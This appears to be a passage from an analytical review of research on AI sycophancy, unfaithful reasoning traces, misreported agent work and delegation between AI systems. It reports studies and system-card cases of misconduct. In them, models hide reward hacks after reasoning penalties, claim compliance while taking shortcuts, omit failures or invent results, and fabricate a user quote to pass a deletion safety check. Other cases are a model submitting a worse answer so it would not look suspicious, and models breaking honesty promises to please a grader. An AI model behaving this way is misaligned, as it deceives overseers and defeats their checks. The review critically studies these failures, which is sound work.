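Scores from tests that use mostly wrong hints may therefore overstate how often a model acknowledges the opinions it follows in ordinary work, where people's opinions are often right. Suppose a model acknowledged 60% of the wrong opinions it followed and 26% of the right ones. If 80% of the opinions it followed were right, its overall rate would be 33%. Failing to acknowledge a correct opinion doesn't make the model's verdict wrong, but it can mislead a manager about how much support she has, because she counts the model's approval as a second judgement when it is partly based on her own.

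The replication did not reproduce Anthropic's original figures for DeepSeek R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often, and the replicators could not explain why. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also rated R1's traces as far more faithful. When they gave the same transcripts to Claude 3 Opus, a model from nearer the time of the original study, the faithfulness score came close to Anthropic's 39%. Upgrading the judge can apparently raise a score even when the model under test hasn't changed.

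### Scores based on summaries

The replication could not read full traces from many of the models that people now use. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models exposed only summaries, so the judge scored those instead. If a summary never invents an admission, its score combines two rates:

share of summaries that mention the hint = share of traces that mention it × share of those mentions that the summary keeps

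A result of 30% could mean that 30% of the traces mentioned the hint and every summary kept the mention, or that 90% of the traces mentioned it and the summaries dropped two-thirds of the mentions. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the hint was missing from the traces or only from the summaries. A high score is more informative because at least that share of the traces must have mentioned the hint.

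For the same reason, scores for older Claude models, which come from full traces, can't be compared directly with scores for newer ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the replication and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. Either the models or the summaries may have changed. The difference between right and wrong hints is more trustworthy, because it also appeared in models whose full traces the judge could read.

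A faithfulness score on summaries does measure what a user can learn from them. If 30% of summaries mention the manager's remark when it swayed the verdict, she will miss its influence in the other 70%, regardless of the step at which the mention was lost.

No published study appears to have tested whether summaries preserve admissions of a user's influence. The nearest evidence comes from security research. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden reasoning of commercial models was more detailed than the summaries that companies provide. An admission may be one clause in pages of work on accounts and deliveries, and so easy to cut, though a good summary would keep it if the user's influence decided the verdict. Developers have both the full reasoning and the summaries, and could settle the question by counting how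 often an admission in the reasoning also appears in the summary.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Training can also change what a model's reasoning trace reveals without improving the model's behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

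Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the use of hacking-related terms fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% seems to describe the model's vocabulary rather than the number of openly discussed hacks. If the run had begun with 100 hacks and the total rose by 26%, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging progress by the language in the traces would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

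In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

OpenAI had found the same danger by deliberately training against suspicious reasoning. Its *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, reports that mild training produced better-behaved agents, but strong pressure taught them to hide their intent while they kept cheating at a significant rate. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier findings as mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes traces harder to monitor.

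These experiments studied cheating on tasks rather than deference to a user, but a similar penalty could plausibly hide sycophancy. If a developer penalized an assistant for writing "she trusts this firm, so I will treat the late deliveries as minor", the assistant could avoid the penalty by judging the deliveries properly, or by still treating them as minor without mentioning the user's trust in the firm.

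## Do agents report truthfully on the work they were given?

An agent vetting a supplier may open hundreds of files, but the manager who assigned the task will probably read only the page it writes at the end. That work report is often her only evidence of what the agent found and how it worked. Misreported work made up 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues counted on Reddit.

The manager can check some of an agent's report against a log of its tool calls. The software that runs the agent can record every call, with the tool used, the request and the result. If the agent writes that it read all 50 contracts but the log contains only 12 of them, the report is false.

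The log has to come from that software, because a record the agent keeps itself is another work report. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes an agent that had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The agent reset the counter after claiming that a user, whose name it had invented, had told it "well done Claude!" Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.001% of monitored completions.

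Even a reliable log can't show how hard the agent tried.

### Agreeing to one method and using another

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studies agents that agree to work in a particular way and then don't. In the paper's opening example, an auditor tells an assistant to open each file individually. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files with a single batch call. The auditor may have a good reason for the instruction, such as a rule that a reviewer must look at every document, and a convincing summary doesn't satisfy that rule.

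Shin measures the problem as the difference between two rates:

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the agent claims to follow the instruction. The actual rate is the share in which it does so, according to the log. An agent that agrees in nine sessions out of ten but complies in only two has a gap of 70 percentage points between the two rates. This gap can hide broken promises, though. If an agent broke its promise in five of ten sessions and followed the instruction without comment in the other five, both rates would be 50% and the gap would be zero.

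In the main experiment, six models each had to check 50 files. Shin tried four wordings of the request, ran ten sessions per model with each wording, and measured the share of files that the agent opened one at a time.

| Model | Default wording | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
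| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

Under the default wording, the agents claimed to comply in at least 90% of sessions but never did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and complied in none. Shin also found no compliance in 90 further sessions that varied the randomness of the models' output or moved the task to medicine, law and education.

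The 0% applies only to the default wording, which Shin summarises as "check these files". It is unclear how firmly those prompts required the models to read each file individually. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to 90% or more in four models, although GPT-4o stayed at 0%. Mentioning a deadline also raised compliance in most models, which is odd if agents take shortcuts to save effort, since a deadline is a reason to hurry. Perhaps the default prompt was so brief that almost any addition made the instruction more prominent.

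When Shin removed the batch tool, average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%. Without the tool, an agent has to open the files one at a time to do the job, so the result mainly shows that two of the models could follow the instruction. Correcting the agent partway through a session also worked in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it, but users can only correct a shortcut they have noticed. Models used the batch tool about as often when it gave deceptive results as when it gave honest ones, so the accuracy of its results seemed not to affect their choice.

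All six models were already several generations behind when Shin published the paper in May 2026, so the table is poor evidence about the agents people use now.

### Can a reader tell from the text alone?

Shin asked ten untrained volunteers to read 29 items from these experiments and judge whether each agent had complied, partly complied or only claimed to. The nine who saw no information about tool calls barely agreed with one another (a score of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The agent had complied in 15 of the items, but the majority recognised none of these.

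That last result is weak evidence of whether the raters believed false reports. Raters who suspected every agent would also fail to recognize any of the 15 compliant sessions, even though they caught every broken promise.

Shin goes further and argues that no reader, human or AI, could ever detect the gap reliably from text. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let B be what the agent did, Y the text it wrote, and f(Y) any judgement that a reader forms from the text. Then:

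I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

In this inequality, I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that a reader can't extract more information about the agent's conduct than the text contains, but it doesn't limit how much the text can contain.

Suppose an agent is told to read each file individually and does so in half of its sessions. Its report quotes a detail from every file in 80% of those sessions and in 20% of the others. A reader who believes only the detailed reports will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A reader can get at most about 0.28 bits of information from the text, out of the 1 bit needed to determine whether the agent followed the instruction.

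Shin's proof reaches its stronger conclusion by changing what the reader has to detect. It defines the gap through a residual:

D = B − E[B | Y]

The residual is the difference between what the agent did and the best prediction of it from the text. Almost by definition, a reader can't use the text to predict the residual, but that doesn't mean the reader can't detect broken promises.

The proof also assumes that the residual is independent of the text. For a yes-or-no question, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the example, if compliance is scored as 1 and non-compliance as 0, the residual for an agent that complied is 0.2 after a detailed report (1 − 0.8) but 0.8 after a vague one (1 − 0.2), so it depends on the text. It would be independent only if the text revealed nothing about compliance or settled the question completely.

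Shin also reports AI models that did better than the human raters. Six models judged the same 29 items from the text alone. They were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%. These preliminary figures are above the 33% that Shin gives for random guessing among three categories, which suggests that the text carried some information.

A judge that answered "compliant" every time would be right 52% of the time, because 15 of the 29 items were compliant. Most of the AI auditors did no better than that, and the best got only two or three more items right. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that these reports gave readers little basis for judging compliance. Neither the experiment nor the theorem rules out better results with a better auditor or more detailed reports.

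### Do agents admit failures?

Most delegators would mind a hidden failure more than an unapproved method. Anthropic tests for hidden failures on much newer models than Shin's. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any predecessor to leave flawed code unreported. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the tests in more detail.

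One evaluation tests whether a model passes on flawed results without comment. Anthropic gave each model a small codebase and asked it to analyse a dataset. Either the data contained a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandled the data. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both identified the problem every time, but Mythos 5 was less explicit about what was wrong.

In one case, the code counted two people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation, told the user and explained how to undo the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them a convention and warned that they lowered the results. The two zeros among 42 records reduce the average age from about 37.0 to 35.2. Both reports were honest, but a manager who skimmed the Mythos 5 report for the average would have copied the wrong number.

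Another test examined whether models summarize coding work honestly. Anthropic took transcripts of earlier training runs in which tests had failed or requested features were missing. It presented each transcript to a model as the model's own work and asked for a status report or a description of the change. Some requests were neutral, while others began with praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" A summary counted as dishonest if the model didn't volunteer the failures.

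Anthropic writes that previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, and that Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but far better than the rest. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card, reports rates of 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

A difference of that size would matter a great deal to a delegator. Suppose one task in five ends in a failure the delegator would want to know about, and the agent never reports a failure that didn't happen. With a 65.2% rate of dishonest summaries, 14% of the reports that mention no failure would omit one. With a 4.6% rate, about 1% would.

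The risk in ordinary work could be higher or lower than in this test. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user, which makes the test harder than typical work. But the transcripts were shorter than those of similar failures in real use, and Anthropic expects models to be most prone to these lapses in long tasks. It trusts the test mainly to rank models. Comparing the requests that included praise with the neutral ones could have shown how much of the dishonesty is sycophancy, but Anthropic's discussion doesn't include that comparison.

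Models can also invent work. Anthropic asked models to run code, read files or query databases when they had no tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided making up a result in 87% of 500 prompts, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic built the set from prompts that an older model, Opus 4.6, had failed. The card also describes mistakes from Anthropic's own use of the model, including a case where Claude claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't.

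### Admitting to a forbidden shortcut

An agent may complete a task in a way the delegator would not accept. The June card includes a test in which models solved problems using Anthropic's internal systems, where loose permissions could expose the answers. Anthropic looked at the episodes in which a model had seen a leaked answer.

In the vast majority of cases, models that had seen leaked information admitted it when asked directly. They volunteered it less often. Only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reported leaks without being instructed to, and even with that instruction, Mythos 5 failed to report them in about 25% of episodes.

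When the system prompt described using leaked information as "cheating", every model became less likely to mention the information in its final explanation. Anthropic interprets this as reduced honesty. Some of the drop could instead come from models that saw the answer but decided not to use it, and so had less reason to mention it. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how often the leaked answer changed the result.

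An agent's reasoning trace can include facts that its report omits. In one training transcript, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history. The task did not prohibit looking at it. The agent acknowledged the solution in its reasoning and used it, but its report to the user mentioned neither the solution nor the history. A manager who read only the report would have thought the agent had solved the problem itself.

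Anthropic's September card gives rates for false reports during training. An automated classifier looked for episodes in which the model's final account contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The published rates are also shares of all episodes, including those in which the model had nothing to hide, so they can't be compared with the 4.6% for summaries of failed work.

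Both sets of figures show a trend towards more honest reporting. In Anthropic's broader behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 also falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier models did. Progress has been uneven, however. Opus 5 was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use leaked answers without telling the user.

Rare failures can still be serious when an agent has permission to act. During real work inside Anthropic, a safety check required a user's explicit approval before a deletion. Fable 5.1 passed the check with a quotation that began "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. The check evidently relied on the agent's account, since comparing the quotation with the user's messages would have shown it was false.

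### Holding back without saying so

A report can describe every action accurately and still mislead if the agent did worse work than it could have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

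An agent might also deliberately underperform because it objects to a task. If it refused openly, the manager would know to find another way to do the work, or to reconsider it. She could instead abandon an approach that works if the agent presented a poor result as an honest attempt.

Holding back is close to the opposite of sycophancy, since the agent departs from what the delegator wants, but it also means she can't take the agent's report at face value. It is harder to catch than a false claim about reading files, because a single failure is weak evidence. Suppose an agent fails half of its hard tasks when it tries and two-thirds when it holds back. If she thought trying and holding back were equally likely beforehand, one failure would raise the chance that it was holding back only from 50% to 57%. She would have to compare many similar tasks to see a pattern.

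Tests for rule-breaking might not reveal when an agent deliberately does poor work. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but an agent can respect every restriction and still underperform on purpose. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 inside the company found no case of the model deliberately underperforming on an evaluation, though a monitor that looks at one transcript at a time could miss such a case.

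### How training could produce misleading reports

Shin offers a theorem about detection and another about causes. The second applies when training rewards only the text that an agent writes, while the user benefits from what the agent does. An agent that promises to read each file and does so then earns the same reward as one that makes the same promise but takes a shortcut, so training does not favor the honest agent.

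Shin's conclusion that a compliance gap is inevitable under such training doesn't follow from the argument. The argument shows that the reward fails to enforce compliance, but an agent that always complied would still earn the maximum. To get a positive gap, Shin also assumes that agents drift towards whatever takes less effort, which is plausible but unproved. The premise about the reward also fits chat training better than agent training, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, rewards task completion. Shin acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover rewards that take account of the tool-call log.

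Shin's comparison of different instructions gives the idea some indirect support. When told to record a reason for each decision, models did so in 97% of cases. They followed an instruction to find and mask personal data before starting an analysis in only 4%, even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. A written reason is visible in the answer, where a person or preference model can reward it, whereas the order of the steps usually isn't. However, Shin didn't vary the reward, and the instructions also differed in difficulty and in how familiar they would have been from training.

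Højmark and colleagues tested more directly whether training teaches models to serve the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise of honesty to its supervisor.

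| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from the documents saying the grader valued honesty. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward, even when OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted something else.

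These were unreleased versions without safety training, so the percentages don't show how a released product behaves. But the result suggests how training could lead to misleading work reports. If a grader judges an agent largely by its report, a model that has learned to satisfy graders may make the report look good even when the work is poor.

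## What happens when one AI system gives work to another?

An orchestrator reading a subagent's report, much like a manager reading an agent's, did not watch the work being done. The orchestrator also writes the subagent's instructions, so it can introduce errors of its own. But most experiments on sycophancy between AI systems study debates, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again.

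### Debates that end in the wrong answer

Developers set up debates in the hope that a model with the right answer will persuade the others. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran five-round debates between two or three agents running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3-70B. They looked at questions on which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, and counted a debate as a failure unless every agent ended with the right answer. Two Llama agents failed in 86% of such cases on a set of common-sense questions. Their overall accuracy was 83.7%, slightly below the 85.0% one Llama model achieved alone.

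The 86% figure is higher than the rate at which agents gave in, because it includes debates in which they still disagreed at the end. Two agents that never changed their minds would score 100%. Adding a judge, which read the debate and picked an answer, cut the failure rate for two Qwen agents from 82% to 41%. But a judge that picked at random between one right and one wrong answer would fail only 50% of the time, so most of that improvement comes from forcing a decision. Accuracy rose by only three points, to about one point above a single Qwen model.

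The researchers also had GPT-5-mini score how much each debater echoed the others without reasoning for itself. The scores correlated strongly (0.90) with how often debaters abandoned right answers. Some of that correlation comes from overlap between the two measures, since GPT-5-mini looked for debaters that changed their answers to match others, and abandoning a right answer always involves changing it.

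Instructing the agents to be more or less agreeable made little difference when both ran on the same model. Two Qwen "peacemakers" scored lowest on the common-sense questions, at 82.0%. The best pair of personas scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% for two agents with no such instruction and 85.5% for one Qwen model working alone.

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) found a different symptom in *CONSENSAGENT*. Across six sets of reasoning problems and three models, sycophancy made debates longer because the agents needed extra rounds to agree. Both results are possible, since two agents that defer to each other in the same round swap answers and still disagree. The CONSENSAGENT system rewrites the agents' prompts based on how the debate is going, and it beat both single models and other multi-agent systems on all six sets.

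### When working alone beats debating

A debate gives each model extra attempts at a question as well as other models' views. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effects of the two. They ran ten copies of one small model for three rounds and took a vote at the end. In the debate, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine between rounds. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer, and in another condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

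| Model and test | One attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
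| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six comparisons, although the two Llama differences could be chance. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens in every comparison. The self-correction scores come from a vote among ten copies, so they don't measure how well one model does by checking its own work. A separate test comes closer to measuring that. In it, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B with ten times the usual output limit scored six points higher than the debating team on the science and logic questions.

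Sycophancy explains only part of the damage. On the arithmetic problems, Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' reasoning. Yet agents adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and agreement within the team fell. The extra text seems to have confused them more than it persuaded them. On the science and logic questions, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, but that figure includes cases where the most common answer was right and switching to it was sensible.

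These were small models with no assigned roles, and identical copies have less new information to exchange. In experiments by Yao, Shang and colleagues, a team of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 66.5% for the better model alone. However, they compared the team with a single attempt by that model, so the gain could come from three attempts and a vote.

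### Six models discuss a user's claim

Unlike these debates, *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) included a user with an opinion. It tested six Llama and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, each paired with a user's incorrect claim about the answer. Each model replied with one word, "correct" or "incorrect", then received the others' votes and could change its own, over five rounds.

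The researchers measured each model's sycophancy in three ways. The agreement rate is the share of all questions on which the model endorses the user's wrong answer. This counts questions that the model would have got wrong in the same way by itself, so a second measure, stance-change sycophancy, leaves them out:

stance-change sycophancy = (questions where the model gave a different answer alone but endorses the user's) ÷ (all questions where it gave a different answer alone)

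The confident sycophancy score uses the same questions but averages the probability the model assigns to endorsing the user. If a model gives "correct" a 45% probability and answers "incorrect", that answer counts as 0 in the stance-change score and 0.45 in this one.

Kasprova and colleagues calculated these scores on one set of questions, turned them into rankings from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and showed the agents their peers' rankings during discussions of new questions. With rankings based on how each model had behaved alone, the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 10.5 percentage points. Without rankings, accuracy fell as the discussion went on. The same rankings raised accuracy by 14 points on 15 subjects not used to calculate them.

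The user was wrong in every discussion, so the study can't show whether the agents would also have rejected true claims. "Incorrect" was always the right vote, and anything that made the agents more contrary would have raised their accuracy. The text that introduced the rankings even referred to "the user's incorrect stance". However, random rankings generally reduced sycophancy less than the real ones, so the agents do seem to have used the information.

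### How much pressure flips a right answer?

Unlike a vote, a subagent's report usually contains arguments. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) took 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and confidently, then added material in favour of one wrong answer. In most conditions, the material consisted of short arguments that three other small models had written in advance.

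| Pressure towards the wrong answer | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed arguments | 35.8% |
| A user insists on it, with no other models | 44.0% |
| Three named models argue for it, in the user's message | 75.8% |
| Three unnamed arguments and a statement that all three agree | 81.0% |
| Three models' arguments, shown as Llama's own earlier replies | 97.8% |
| Three models' arguments, shown as the output of a tool | 98.0% |
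| Three nearly nonsensical arguments, shown as the output of a tool | 99.8% |

The low end of the paper's highlighted range, 44% to 98%, was measured with a lone user and no other AI system. Across the 12 main conditions, the rate ranged from 10% to almost 100%.

The results for tool output are the most relevant to delegation, because an orchestrator often receives a subagent's report in that form. Making the arguments nearly nonsensical cut the rate from 75.8% to 30.3% when they appeared in a user's message, but made no such difference when they appeared as tool output. An orchestrator that behaved like this model would accept a bad report as readily as a good one.

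When one of the three models argued for the right answer, the rate fell from 75.8% to 5.3% for arguments in the user's message, and from about 98% to 44.3% for arguments in tool output. Stating the right answer without giving reasons produced 80% to 90% of the benefit when the arguments came in the user's message, so the model seems to have responded mainly to which answers others endorsed. Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend building dissent into multi-agent systems, but they knew which answer the dissenter should defend, and a developer usually won't know this.

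The percentages depend heavily on the model and the method. Pressure from three named models flipped 87% of Mistral-7B's right answers but only 8% of Qwen2.5-7B's. The paper also infers flips from the model's internal activity instead of counting the letters it prints. An answer counts as flipped if that activity is closer to the usual pattern for the wrong answer than to the usual pattern for the right one. The prompt also ended with an opening bracket, which forced the model to choose immediately. Without the bracket, the flip rate under pressure from four unanimous models was 68% instead of 80%.

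### Finding the effect inside the model

Kumarappan and Mujoo used a technique called activation patching to find where in the model the pressure takes effect. Llama-3.1-8B passes text through 32 layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Patching copies the hidden state from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the question alone, so that the model gives the right answer, and save the hidden state at each layer.
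2. Run the question with the wrong arguments added, so that the model gives the wrong answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one chosen layer replace the hidden state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

share restored = (P with the patch − P under pressure) ÷ (P without pressure − P under pressure)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If a patch at an early layer changes nothing, the later layers must still be taking in information from the wrong arguments. If a patch restores the right answer, the arguments have had their harmful effect by that layer.

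Patches at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. A patch at layer 14 restored about 38% of the lost probability, one at layer 16 about 87%, and one at layer 18 or later about 97%. The effect ran through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text.

This result shows where the effect occurs, but not that these layers have anything to do with agreeableness. When the model answers ordinary questions, its answer also becomes readable from the hidden state between roughly layers 14 and 19, so the pressure seems to act where the model forms any answer. The paper's other tests support this interpretation, since pressure mainly weakened activity that normally accompanies reasoning about such questions, and the researchers found no separate mechanism for sycophancy.

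### Is preference training to blame?

More direct evidence about the cause comes from Kumarappan and Mujoo, who tested four model families before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model flipped at least as often as the assistant. In the Qwen family, training reduced the rate from 92% to 38% when the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that this training partly protects against the weakness and does not cause it. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame RLHF for the conformity in their debates, but they tested only models that had already been through such training, so their experiment can't show whether RLHF is the cause.

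The base-model result is good evidence that a model can copy a wrong answer from its prompt without preference training, but it is weaker evidence about sycophancy in general. A base model continues text, so after three passages that give the answer as A, it is likely to write A again whether or not it has any tendency to please. Backing down after an objection that gives no reasons is a different behaviour, and the comparison of training stages by Yao, Parihar and colleagues suggests that it comes largely from later training.

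### Why debates are weak evidence about delegation

In a debate, every agent sees the original question, works out its own answer and reads what the others wrote, but a subagent may see only the instructions that the orchestrator writes for it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a working example, a system that writes computer-checkable proofs. Its subagents cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and act only on the instructions, notes and files they receive.

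The orchestrator may see only the final report. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this unequal information makes delegation between AI systems a principal-agent problem. Unlike a debater, the orchestrator also decides what to ask, whether to accept the reply and whether to ask again. This control could create the authority gradient that Tomašev and colleagues warn about.

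These differences could make sycophancy either weaker or stronger. A subagent faces no majority and no repeated rounds of persuasion. But it has no other agent to contradict the brief, and a single dissenter made a very large difference in the experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo. The usual measure, the share of right answers that an agent abandons, doesn't apply to an orchestrator that delegated a question because it had no answer.

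### Errors that enter through the brief

Few experiments test orchestrators and subagents directly. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a subagent defers to its brief. It tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on simple factual questions, such as the release years of five books. In one condition, a single agent searched the web. In another, an orchestrator had to pass each item to a subagent running on the same model, and received only the subagent's final answer.

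For facts from before the models' training data ended, the single agent and the delegating system both averaged 77% accuracy. For later facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating system 66%. The largest drop was for GPT-5 on economic growth rates for 2025, from 89% to 35%.

One cause was that orchestrators added details the user had not given. When GPT-5 had to delegate a question about a book published after its training and specified the kind of work, it named the right kind 6% of the time. When it searched for itself, its first queries got this right 63% of the time. For example, a user asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, came out, and GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with that title. The subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question.

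The subagent in that case had no obvious reason to doubt the brief, but in another case it did. GPT-5 asked for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is also the title of a 2026 novel. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results, but guessed 1913 and did not correct the mistake. GPT-5 then gave 1913 as its final answer.

This looks like deference to the brief, although the subagent may just have been following an instruction to look for a film. Stojanovska and colleagues don't report how often subagents kept to a false premise after finding evidence against it, so the example shows only that this can happen.

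Subagents also failed to report obstacles. In one case, an orchestrator told its subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked access. The subagent didn't mention this, so the orchestrator sent further requests that failed for the same reason. On items where a website blocked access, single agents still answered correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for systems that had to delegate. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little.

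### Caveats that disappear on the way back

A careful report is of little use if the orchestrator misrepresents it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, use material from subordinates. They wrote this material in advance, without live subagents, so that they could change one feature at a time.

One test examined how faithfully agents pass information upwards. An agent acting as the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote a report from witnesses' evidence. Two of the witnesses' claims each came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a provisional result. Depending on the model, between 20% and 65% of these claims, when cited in the report, appeared without either limitation. The share that lost at least one limitation is probably higher, because the test counted a claim as a failure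 only if it lost both.

The agents were much better at catching errors they could check. When a lawyer's argument misstated a fact about a court case and the correct record was available, only 2.9% of the agents' rulings repeated the error as true.

In the remaining test, agents had to accept or reject scientific papers. Three vague reviews opposed the decision a real conference had made, and one detailed review supported it. Claude Opus 5 sided with the vague majority in 20% of cases, and GLM-5.3 did so in up to 71%.

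These figures do not all reflect deference, because a model might have disagreed with the conference anyway. So Xie and colleagues compared them with each model's decisions from the paper alone. Seeing the reviews did not raise the figure for Opus 5 but raised it by 47 percentage points for GLM-5.3. Telling the agents to weigh arguments instead of counting votes lowered how often they followed the majority, from 48% to 28% on average. It also lowered how often they sided with a majority whose reviews were detailed and agreed with the conference, from 99% to 91%.

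A second agent made the final decision after reading the first agent's recommendation. Before the added instruction, it agreed with the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, so it corrected very little. The second agent could have agreed without deferring to the first, because both read the same paper and reviews.

### How a user's mistake could return as confirmation

In *Lost in Delegation*, the false premise came from the orchestrator, but it could equally come from the user. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that a supplier is financially sound and asks her assistant to check.

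| Message | What it contains | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to assistant | "I think this firm is sound. Can you check?" | |
| Assistant to subagent | "Find evidence that this firm is sound" | That the idea came from the manager |
| Subagent to assistant | "Profits are up and debts are low. I did not look for lawsuits" | Any evidence against the firm |
| Assistant to manager | "A separate check confirmed that the firm is sound" | The slanted brief and the missing search |

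The subagent has said nothing false, and it may not even be sycophantic, since it did what the brief asked. It can't discount the manager's opinion because it doesn't know she has one. She now appears to have an independent check that supports her own judgement in the firm's favour, but her judgement shaped that check. As with copied approvals, the agreement adds much less support than she thinks.

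There is some evidence for each step by which a user's mistaken view could affect delegated work. Models shift towards a user's stated view, and orchestrators put false premises into briefs. Xie and colleagues cite experiments in which the intended use of a label biased which label a model assigned, so a brief that reveals the hoped-for result might bias a subagent similarly. At least one subagent kept to a false premise despite contrary search results, and orchestrators often drop caveats. But no published experiment appears to have followed a user's mistaken view through the brief to the subagent and back.

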